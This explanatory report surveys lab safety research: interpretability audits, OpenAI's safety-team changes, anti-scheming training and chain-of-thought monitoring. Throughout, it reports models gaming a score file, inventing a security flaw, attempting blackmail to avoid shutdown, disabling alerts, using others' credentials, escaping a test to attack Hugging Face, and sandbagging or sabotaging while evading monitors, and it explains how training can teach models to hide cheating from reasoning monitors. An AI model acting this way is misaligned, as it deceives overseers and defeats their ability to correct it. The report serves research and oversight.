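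Google DeepMind also kept working on SAEs. In December 2025, it released Gemma Scope 2, a set of SAEs and transcoders for every size of its downloadable Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Outsiders can use the transcoders to trace circuits in the style of Anthropic's work. The release required a great deal of computing power, so the team was still investing in the older methods after it shifted its priorities.

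### OpenAI's sparse models

OpenAI tried to make the network itself simpler, rather than use an SAE to produce a simple description of a complicated one. In an ordinary model, each neuron connects to thousands of others, so even a small calculation can spread through much of the network. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained models in which nearly all the weights were zero, and published the results in November 2025 as *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could use very few inputs, which made the model less likely to spread a concept across many neurons.

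The main experiment used 20 simple tasks involving Python code, in which the model had to choose between two possible next tokens. For each task, the researchers removed as many parts of the model as they could while keeping its performance above a fixed standard, and treated what was left as the circuit. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

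One task was to close quoted text with the right mark. Python allows single or double quotation marks, but the two ends have to match. The researchers could follow the whole calculation. Two neurons in an early layer detected the quotation mark and its type. An attention head in a later layer then found the opening mark and copied its type to the end of the text, where the model produced the matching mark. The model could still do the task with only this small circuit, but failed when the researchers removed it.

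This explanation is more complete than those circuit tracing usually provides, because the researchers read the model's own connections instead of a transcoder's approximation of them. But for a model of a given size, making the weights sparser led to worse predictions as well as simpler circuits. Larger models improved this trade-off, but a sparse model still needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an equally capable ordinary model, which a frontier lab could not afford for a commercial product. Google DeepMind likewise saw some progress on models designed to be interpretable, but no sign that they would become cheap enough for frontier use.

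Sparse models could still help if they revealed patterns that ordinary models share. Gao and colleagues trained "bridges" to translate between the activations of a sparse model and those of an ordinary one. Their results were preliminary, and nobody knows whether studying a circuit for matching quotation marks helps much in understanding how a large model would plan a deception.

OpenAI also continued to use SAEs on larger models. In June 2025, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to do one narrow thing badly, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. They compared GPT-4o's SAE features before and after such training and found several linked to "misaligned personas". The most important feature responded most strongly to text involving morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made a normal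 model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour was enough to reverse most of the misalignment.

This result is closer to ordinary safety work than the research on sparse models is, because GPT-4o was a commercial product and companies often train models further for special purposes. It is also an example of SAEs helping with discovery. But the researchers studied versions of GPT-4o that they had deliberately made worse, so the result doesn't show how often OpenAI's released models have this problem.

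### How far interpretability enters release decisions

Anthropic has gone furthest in using interpretability before releasing models. The work on Sonnet 4.5 was part of its audit of the model before release in September 2025. The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model and its safety tests, also includes interpretability work on the causes of concerning behaviour.

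Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to several cases from the Opus 4.6 audit. In one, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file containing the score. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. In another case, the model failed to find a security flaw in some code and invented one. The lens showed "panic" when the model switched to inventing a flaw and "fake" just before it began to describe it.

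An auditor reading the full record could have spotted both deceptions without the lens, because it shows the model editing the file and inventing the flaw. The lens adds evidence about whether the model was confused or represented its actions as deceptive, which could matter to a lab deciding how to respond. Nanda similarly argued in his talk that if a model put a security hole in monitoring code, people might dismiss it as confusion unless researchers could explain rigorously what had happened and why.

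Gurnee and colleagues also re-examined whether Sonnet 4.5 behaved well only because it recognised tests. In their scenario, the model works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. The researchers then removed workspace directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". With these removed, the model wrote that it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%).

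The model still refused in the other 167, often giving ethical reasons, so recognising the test only partly explains its good behaviour. Nanda also doubts that the experiment isolates what the model believed. Removing the directions makes the model less likely to write words such as "fake", and a model that hasn't written that a scenario is fake may act differently for that reason alone. He thinks the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

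The lens may eventually become a routine auditing tool. In tests with an AI agent that audits other models, Nanda judged it moderately better than SAEs in some settings, but it was much worse at explaining unexpected language switches and cheating on tasks. He planned to reproduce the lens for audits of Gemini and expected it to be moderately useful there.

So far, interpretability has mainly influenced how Anthropic reads its test results. It showed that the 0% for Sonnet 4.5 was not a reliable measure of alignment, which is useful to know when deciding whether to release a model. But it did not stop the release of either Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.6. Google DeepMind's probes help catch misuse of a model that is already public. OpenAI's sparse models are too small to need a release decision of this kind.

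### "Detection is not prevention"

The reviewers for the AI Safety Index objected to the industry's reliance on interpretability and chain-of-thought monitoring because "detection is not prevention". The Future of Life Institute recommended that Anthropic treat prevention as seriously as detection. A lab that finds signs of deception in a model still has to remove the tendency or keep the model from causing harm.

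Some interpretability tools already do more than detect problems. A probe can block a dangerous request before the model answers it. OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment diagnosed the problem, then reversed most of the damage with a small amount of corrective training. Prevention also needs detection, because a lab can't tell whether a new training method has made a model safer if the model recognises tests and behaves well only during them.

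The workspace paper describes a more direct form of prevention, called counterfactual reflection training. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to respond with ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. They did not train it on how to act when nobody interrupted, but its behaviour improved then too, and the lens now showed words such as "honest" and "integrity". When the researchers removed these representations, most of the improvement disappeared, which suggests that the training worked by changing the concepts the model used.

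Nanda liked the result but thought several other theories of how models work could also have inspired the method. That weakens the result as evidence for a workspace but not as a reply to the reviewers, because prevention depends on whether the model's behaviour improves, not on which theory is right. A more serious limitation is that a model might learn to produce ethical language internally without becoming safer in situations the researchers never tested. This risk would be greater if a lab trained a model directly against the lens, because the model could learn to avoid the representations the lens detects while continuing to misbehave.

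The reply also depends on labs acting on what they find. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. With better interpretability, a lab could learn that a model was unsafe, but a weaker pledge would give it more freedom to release the model anyway.

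## OpenAI's safety teams from Superalignment to Preparedness

Outsiders can find a pledge of resources for safety research as hard to check as a pledge to pause. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Ten months later it closed the team that led this work, and it has since closed or reorganised several other safety groups. Critics see the changes as a withdrawal from safety research, while OpenAI says it has integrated the work into other parts of the company.

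### The pledge of July 2023

OpenAI thought superintelligence might arrive within the decade and acknowledged that it had no way to steer such a system. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the new Superalignment team, which set out to solve the problem within four years. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on vast amounts of computing power. To judge whether they could trust it, the researchers would search its behaviour and internal activity for problems. They would also deliberately train misaligned models to check that their methods caught the worst cases.

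OpenAI worded its compute pledge in two ways in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). It committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort" in the introduction and "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" in the main text.

The longer version is ambiguous. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune investigation, quotes a source who said that the company never explained how to calculate the amount. It could have meant "20% each year for four years", "5% a year for four years", or even 1% or 2% a year for three years, with most of the total in the fourth.

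To see how much this matters, suppose OpenAI had secured 1,000 chips by July 2023. The table shows how many of them the work would get each year, with the total in chip-years (one chip running for one year).

| Interpretation | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| 5% a year | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| 2% for three years, then 14% | 20 | 20 | 20 | 140 | 200 |

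Allocating 5% a year adds up to 20% over four years, but it gives the work only a quarter of the compute it would get at 20% each year. The gap is even wider in the first year, which was also the team's last, with possible amounts ranging from 20 chips to 200.

The pledge also covered only the computing power OpenAI had already secured, so it would not have grown with the company. If OpenAI had ten times as many chips by 2027, the promised 20% would be only 2% of the new total. In the main text, OpenAI promised the computing power to the problem rather than to the Superalignment team. It expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted their work towards the 20%.

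### Weak models supervising strong ones

In December 2023, the team published its first paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). Its starting point was that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on human judgement. If a superhuman model wrote a million lines of complicated code, people could not reliably judge whether the code was safe to run.

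Nobody could test how well people supervise superhuman models, because no such models existed. Burns and colleagues instead had a weak model supervise a strong one. They hoped the strong model would already know how to do a task from its earlier training, so that the weak model would only have to show it what the task was and could make mistakes without passing all of them on.

For each task, the experiment had three steps:

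1. The researchers trained a small model on correct answers, then had it label new examples. Some of its labels were wrong.
2. They trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision. They called this score the ceiling.

They then calculated how much of the gap between the weak model and the ceiling the student had closed:

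performance gap recovered = (student − weak model) / (ceiling − weak model)

If the weak model gets 60% of the questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 percentage points, or half the gap. A student that only copied the weak model would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

The researchers used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which needed about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest.

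| Task | Gap recovered with simple training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when the models were closer in size | Using models of intermediate size as a chain of teachers |
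| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% | Extra training without labels, though a large gap remained |

The biggest improvement came from the confidence reward, which rewarded the student for keeping its own answer even when the supervisor's label differed. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the typical recovery on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. According to *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), OpenAI's summary of the paper, the resulting model performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, although its supervisor was only about as capable as GPT-2. But no method worked well on all three tasks.

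Students also learned some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first, then fell as it trained longer on the flawed labels. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on language questions. But the researchers could find that moment only by checking against the correct answers, which nobody would have when supervising a superhuman model. A later theoretical study, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), also concluded that a strong model should not train too long on weak labels. It further found that the weak supervisor's quality limits how well the student can do.

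The poor result on people's preferences matters most for safety, because predicting those preferences is a central step in RLHF. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably work badly on superhuman models without new techniques. They presented their improvements as evidence that researchers could make progress, not as methods ready for use.

The real problem may also be harder than the experiment. The student models had learned from text by people who could already do the tasks, so the right answers may have been unusually easy to draw out. A superhuman model would have no examples of superhuman work to learn from. It might also imitate human errors more easily than the students imitated a small model's errors, because it would have learned a great deal about how people think.

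The experiment did achieve its main purpose of turning a question about future AI into one researchers could test immediately. OpenAI released the code and announced $10 million in grants for outside researchers working on superhuman alignment. But one of Kahn's sources said a lack of computing power had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

### The end of the team in May 2024

Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in May 2024. As a board member, Sutskever had voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He publicly regretted the vote and never returned to work after OpenAI reinstated Altman. Kahn's sources said that his absence left the team without the only member who had enough influence to get it computing power.

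Leike wrote in a series of public posts explaining his departure that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He also wanted OpenAI to spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models (Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024).

About six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI never kept the 20% pledge. The team received its chips through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and senior managers routinely turned down its requests for more between budgets. Most of the sources said this grew worse after the fight over Altman, although one said the team had struggled to get chips from the start. Kahn does not name the sources, who feared losing their jobs or their OpenAI shares, and OpenAI did not respond to him,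 but Leike's public account agrees with theirs on the main point.

All the sources said that the team never received close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. This is strong evidence that OpenAI did not give the team 20% each year, but weaker evidence that it broke the pledge on every interpretation, because Kahn doesn't report what share the team did receive. A first-year share of 4%, for example, would have been far below 20%, but only slightly below the 5% a year from an even four-year split, and double the 2% under the version that left most of the computing power until the fourth year. The rejected requests are more damaging to OpenAI, since they suggest that the team could have used more chips and managers preferred to use them elsewhere.

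OpenAI reassigned the roughly 25 people who remained. It told Bloomberg it was "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. In their reply to Leike, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, said OpenAI needed rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn interpreted this as a shift from theoretical work on future models to testing models under development. Such a shift could end much of the work the Superalignment team was meant to do, even if the total amount of safety work stayed the same.

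Transformer counted eight people known for their concern about AI safety who had recently left OpenAI, including Sutskever and Leike. OpenAI had reportedly fired two of the others, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Both were among the main researchers on the weak-to-strong paper. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI). He was the former researcher whose estimate of departures Goldman reported that August.

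### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, left. The team advised on how prepared OpenAI and the rest of the world were for AGI. Its economic research went to the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, but Brundage did not explain where the other staff would go, according to Fortune (2024). The team mostly worked on policy, so its closure is poor evidence about how much technical safety research OpenAI did.

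OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. The company had described the team's purpose as keeping AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, reports that OpenAI moved the members to other roles and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, chief futurist. Achiam had left OpenAI by August, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of AI safety teams, left in July.

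Later that month, a larger reorganisation put OpenAI's safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety work had become harder to coordinate because OpenAI was training models faster and had much less time between releases. He wanted safety teams to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and products, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), which cites reporting by Wired.

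Chen's argument is plausible, because a safety team that takes part in training can suggest changes early, while one that sees a model only when it is nearly finished can do little except ask for a delay. But the same arrangement could make it harder for safety staff to object, because their manager would also be responsible for the research they were criticising.

### The dispute over Preparedness

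OpenAI set up the Preparedness team in 2023 to test its models for catastrophic risks. Palazzolo reports in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that the team's founder, Aleksander Mądry, moved to another research role in 2024. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI hired from Anthropic in February 2026, became the team's leader that year.

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July and given responsibility for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, the company presented this as a simplification before its planned stock-market listing. The report drew particular attention because in July OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging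 Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web. The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI that improves itself, all of whom reported to Jain. It gave the same statement to ETV Bharat, which published it in *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026).

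The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) points out that OpenAI and the Financial Times agree on much of the new arrangement. Both say that senior staff are in charge of separate subjects. Scandinaro stayed at the company to work on the implications of self-improving AI, and nobody appears to have lost a job. They disagree over whether these people still form a team. OpenAI did not say in its statement how many people were in Preparedness or who combined their findings into one judgement. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when The Next Web added OpenAI's denial on 18 August, and the dispute appears unresolved.

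A central safety team can compare risks across subjects and has a clear duty to speak up, but the people who build the models may ignore its warnings. Specialists who work alongside the engineers may understand a danger sooner, but they may find it harder to oppose a release that their colleagues want.

OpenAI continued to use the Preparedness Framework, its published rules for dangerous models, after the reorganisation. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the company paused parts of its training in August and judged that Astra, then an unreleased model, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. The framework required a pause in development at that level. OpenAI has not disclosed who made the decision, so this does not show that the new structure works as well as the old one.

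### The dismissals of October 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. It accused them of mishandling sensitive information. They replied in an open letter that they had acted within the company's working norms.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, an independent organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave him for his firing was how he communicated with METR, which was part of his job. He believed he was really fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had objected to how much he talked to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking intellectual property, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

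OpenAI rejected this explanation in a statement quoted in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* (The Financial Express). It said its investigation had found a breach that went beyond what the letter described, and that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. But it did not describe the breach, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

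Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the researchers also feared OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to step back from outside safety auditors. So far, that has not happened. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR.

Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the firings, it lost people central to its safety work. Korbak and Balesni were lead authors on an influential paper about chain-of-thought monitoring, according to a comment quoted in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz expects the firings to discourage other employees from speaking openly. If he is right, outsiders will find it harder to learn about later changes to OpenAI's safety teams.

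### Withdrawal or integration

The departures are the most visible evidence that OpenAI has withdrawn from safety research, but they don't show whether the number of safety staff has fallen, because news reports cover prominent people who leave far more often than junior researchers who join. Besides Sutskever, Leike and Heidecke, the company lost John Schulman, a co-founder who led alignment work and moved to Anthropic in August 2024, and Lilian Weng, Heidecke's predecessor, who left to help found another AI company. These changes of leadership probably disrupted long projects.

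Some people also continued their research after their team closed. Leo Gao, one of the main researchers on the weak-to-strong paper, went on to lead OpenAI's work on sparse autoencoders and, as late as November 2025, on sparse models. His case fits OpenAI's account of integration, but it doesn't show what happened to the rest of the team of about 25.

In its 2026 answers to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI still listed the automation of alignment research, which had been the Superalignment team's central plan. This also suggests that it did not abandon the subject. However, the questionnaire dates from April, before the July reorganisation and the dispute over Preparedness, and OpenAI gave no staff numbers.

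In the institute's tally, OpenAI's safety publications dipped in 2025 but had returned to the 2024 rate by early 2026. Some of the 2024 papers must have come from work that began before the Superalignment team closed, but this is much less likely for the later ones.

OpenAI kept doing safety research, but the evidence suggests that its priorities shifted from controlling superintelligence towards testing and monitoring current models. Describing this change as "integration" leaves out that managers were turning down the Superalignment team's requests for chips while the team still existed. Altman and Brockman described such a shift in 2024, and OpenAI's later spending is consistent with it. In August 2026, the company said that new safeguards, including more monitoring and stricter isolation of tests, would add an average of 20% to the computing power needed for some parts of training. OpenAI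 may now use more computing power for safety than it did in 2023, but less for research on controlling superintelligence.

Internal records could show how far each account is right.

| Record | Expected if OpenAI withdrew | Expected if it integrated the work |
|---|---|---|
| What former Superalignment staff did a year later | Most had left or worked on products | Most did alignment research in other teams |
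| Computing power for alignment research | Fell after May 2024 | Held steady or rose, within other teams' budgets |
| Requests for extra chips | Managers refused safety teams more often than others | Managers treated safety teams much like others |
| Objections to a release | Safety staff raised fewer, or managers overruled more | Safety staff raised them earlier, and some led to changes |

The computing figures would need a fixed definition of alignment research. Otherwise, OpenAI could report an increase by reclassifying product monitoring as alignment research. The figures would also need to cover several quarters before and after each reorganisation.

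Outsiders could fill in part of the first row by following the team's members through public profiles and the author lists of later papers, but they can't track chip requests or internal objections this way. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, another post by Mowshowitz, the four assessors will see more, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to OpenAI's researchers. One assessor, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this.

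Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz considers the access weaker than the employee-level access Altman promised in September. The assessors' present task is to assess the models and safeguards, so even full access would not settle the question of resources unless OpenAI also asked them to examine budgets and staffing.

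## Safety research beyond interpretability at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Outside interpretability, all three labs study how to keep models from deceiving people, but their emphasis differs. OpenAI trains its models to reason about written rules and reads their reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Google DeepMind tests whether a model could deceive people without being caught, and looks for ways to supervise models more capable than people. Anthropic builds models with deliberate flaws, audits Claude before release and has begun to use Claude to do some alignment research.

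### OpenAI's training against scheming

A model schemes if it pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing another aim. Training this away is difficult because punishing it may only teach the model to hide it better. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an attempt to avoid that outcome. OpenAI did most of the training, and Apollo Research led the testing.

The researchers couldn't observe scheming directly, so they counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They found them in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. They then trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read a short set of rules and reason about them before acting. The rules forbade covert actions and strategic deception, and required the model to report any breach. A model that couldn't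 comply had to refuse the task and alert someone. The researchers hoped the models would learn to follow the principles rather than just avoid getting caught.

Other researchers independently built the test scenarios, more than 180 across 26 evaluations, so that the models would face situations unlike those in training. OpenAI also tested the models on prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations, where a model might falsely claim to have fixed a user's code.

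| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions by o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions by o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in realistic conversations | 31.4% | 14.2% |

The training made covert actions about 30 times rarer but reduced deception in realistic conversations by only about half. OpenAI measured the two differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable. It doesn't fully understand why deception fell less, but one possible reason is that the models recognised the covert-action scenarios as tests. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed thoughts about being tested from a model's reasoning, and rarer when they inserted such thoughts. The training also made the models more aware of tests, so some of the thirtyfold improvement may disappear in real use. Anthropic faced the same problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5's 0% misalignment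 rate.

OpenAI's later *How we measure alignment* complicates this explanation. It reports that models that often reasoned about being tested obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Recognising a test can evidently make a model look worse as well as better, perhaps depending on the purpose it infers for the test. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests seem more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often one will misbehave.

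OpenAI runs fixed tests and also monitors agents working inside the company. One agent disabled security alerts because it interpreted an instruction not to send Slack messages as covering them. The company also gives "auditor" agents a lot of computing power to try to provoke bad behaviour in models. The auditors change the task each time based on how the model responds. These audits have found models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user.

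### The case for readable reasoning

The anti-scheming study depended on the researchers' ability to read the models' chains of thought. Two months before the study was published, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) had urged developers to protect that ability. The paper had 41 authors, including 11 from Google DeepMind, six from OpenAI, five from Anthropic and one from Meta. None listed an affiliation with xAI or a Chinese developer. Four other experts, including Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, endorsed the paper. The authors wrote as individuals, so it did not commit their employers to anything. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in 2026 were all authors, though none worked at OpenAI when the paper came out.

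Their argument starts from the transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models. A transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers before it writes each token. A result from a late layer can return to an early one only through the text the model writes. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model has 50 layers and each can perform one step of reasoning. If a plan needs 200 steps in a row, the model must write down intermediate results and read them back. The most dangerous plans probably need long reasoning, so they should leave traces in the text. Those traces should be readable, because models trained on human writing tend to use words in their ordinary sense.

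Models also tend to write out their reasoning when a task doesn't require it. For example, one wrote that it was transferring money because a website had instructed it to. This tendency helps a monitor, but Korbak and colleagues regard it as less dependable than a need to reason in writing, since a model could lose the tendency without becoming less capable.

Even readable reasoning can be incomplete. Anthropic researchers showed in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) that models may use a hint to reach an answer without mentioning it. Some harmful acts need little reasoning, and a model could do the incriminating part internally while writing something innocent. Korbak and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring reasoning alongside other safety methods, and warn that harmless-looking reasoning is not strong evidence that a model is safe.

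#### How training can teach a model to hide its intentions

Developers usually train reasoning models with rewards for the final result, which gives a model no incentive to leave a plan to cheat out of its reasoning. Penalising suspicious reasoning creates that incentive. Suppose cheating on a coding task earns a reward of 10, honest work earns 6 on average because it sometimes fails, and the penalty for writing about cheating is 8. Cheating then earns 2 if the model writes about it, which is less than honest work earns, but still earns 10 if the model doesn't.

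| What the model does | Reward for the result | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats and writes about it | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Works honestly | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 10 | 0 | 10 |

With the penalty, honest work earns more reward than open cheating, but cheating that the reasoning doesn't mention earns the most. The suspicious text disappears whether the model stops cheating or hides it, so a developer who looked only at the reasoning might think the problem was solved and put more trust in a monitor that was no longer useful.

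Korbak and colleagues also describe less direct pressures. If the people who rate answers can see the reasoning, their preferences may shape it. Limiting the length of the reasoning may lead a model to skip important steps. Even if a developer uses a monitor only to find and fix training tasks that reward cheating, several rounds of this may favour models whose cheating the monitor misses.

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure how readable their models' reasoning is, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. For instance, a lab might go back to an earlier version if the reasoning became harder to follow during training. The researchers did not propose an absolute rule, because some training on the reasoning might improve alignment enough to justify a small loss of readability. They also did not recommend showing the reasoning to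 users, since embarrassing examples could push companies to train the reasoning to look safe.

### OpenAI's monitoring becomes less reliable

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations of how well a monitor can work out what a model is doing, and the first results were encouraging. In one type, the researchers change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change affected the model's behaviour. Monitors that read the reasoning did far better than those that saw only actions and answers. Two large reinforcement learning runs did not noticeably reduce monitorability, though OpenAI cautioned that much larger ones might.

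The same study found that a small model that reasons for longer can nearly match a large model that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra cost a "monitorability tax". In March 2026, OpenAI still considered its models' reasoning generally easy to monitor. The next month, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) publicly released most of the test data.

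GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. The model's system card called the decline in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

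These results mostly show what Astra can do when instructed to hide, not what it does without that instruction. OpenAI found no sign that it concealed messages in ordinary-looking text, and judged it better aligned than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This drop is less reassuring given that Astra is also better at avoiding flags. To the extent that the monitors relied on Astra's reasoning, they may have missed some misbehaviour that they would have caught in Sol.

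One suspected cause is a change of architecture. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) describes researchers' concern over reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth". This design passes activations through the same layers repeatedly, so a model can take more steps before it has to write anything down. Korbak and colleagues had warned about such designs the year before. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote that warning (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). He maintains that the company is committed to keeping its models' reasoning interpretable.

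Architecture is probably only part of the explanation. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, found that some architectural changes help models reason without writing, and that making the underlying model better at predicting text does too. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also increase a model's control over its reasoning. The researchers measured these two abilities as stand-ins for monitorability, which they acknowledge are imperfect, and concluded that models will become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. If they are right, a lab could follow the advice never to train on the reasoning and still lose much of the benefit.

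The decline appears to have continued. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors in some tests, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, another post by Mowshowitz. He sees no plan to reverse the trend and expects monitoring the reasoning to have little value where it matters most. For now, monitors with access to both reasoning and actions can still catch some attempts at sabotage. Mowshowitz says Apollo's assessment of OpenAI will cover the claim that any reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

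*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), a paper from outside the labs, describes a possible remedy. It rewarded models for reasoning that carries more information about their final output, and this recovered most or all of the lost monitorability in three model organisms with degraded reasoning. Although the method trains on the reasoning, it doesn't reward the reasoning for looking innocent. It is much less clear whether this would work on a frontier model that can deliberately control its reasoning.

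### Google DeepMind's two lines of defence

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's safety plan. It divides the risks of artificial general intelligence into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, which arise from interactions between many people and AI systems. The plan concentrates on misuse and misalignment. To address misalignment, Google DeepMind aims first to train the model to have the right aims and, in case that fails, to limit the damage by monitoring the model and restricting what it can access.

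The first line depends on scalable oversight, and one of the lab's main approaches is debate between two copies of a model. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested this in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), using weaker models in place of human judges. Judges did better after a debate than after hearing a single adviser who had to argue for an assigned answer. But debate was clearly better than letting judges answer on their own only when the debaters had read a text that the judge could not see. When the debaters and the judge had the same information, the results were mixed. This is a significant weakness, because a model far more capable than its supervisors may differ from them mainly in how well it reasons.

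Google DeepMind has also tried to make models harder to mislead. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues trained models to respond to a prompt with a misleading addition as they would without it. This reduces sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Later research suggests that the training can also entrench misaligned tendencies a model already has.

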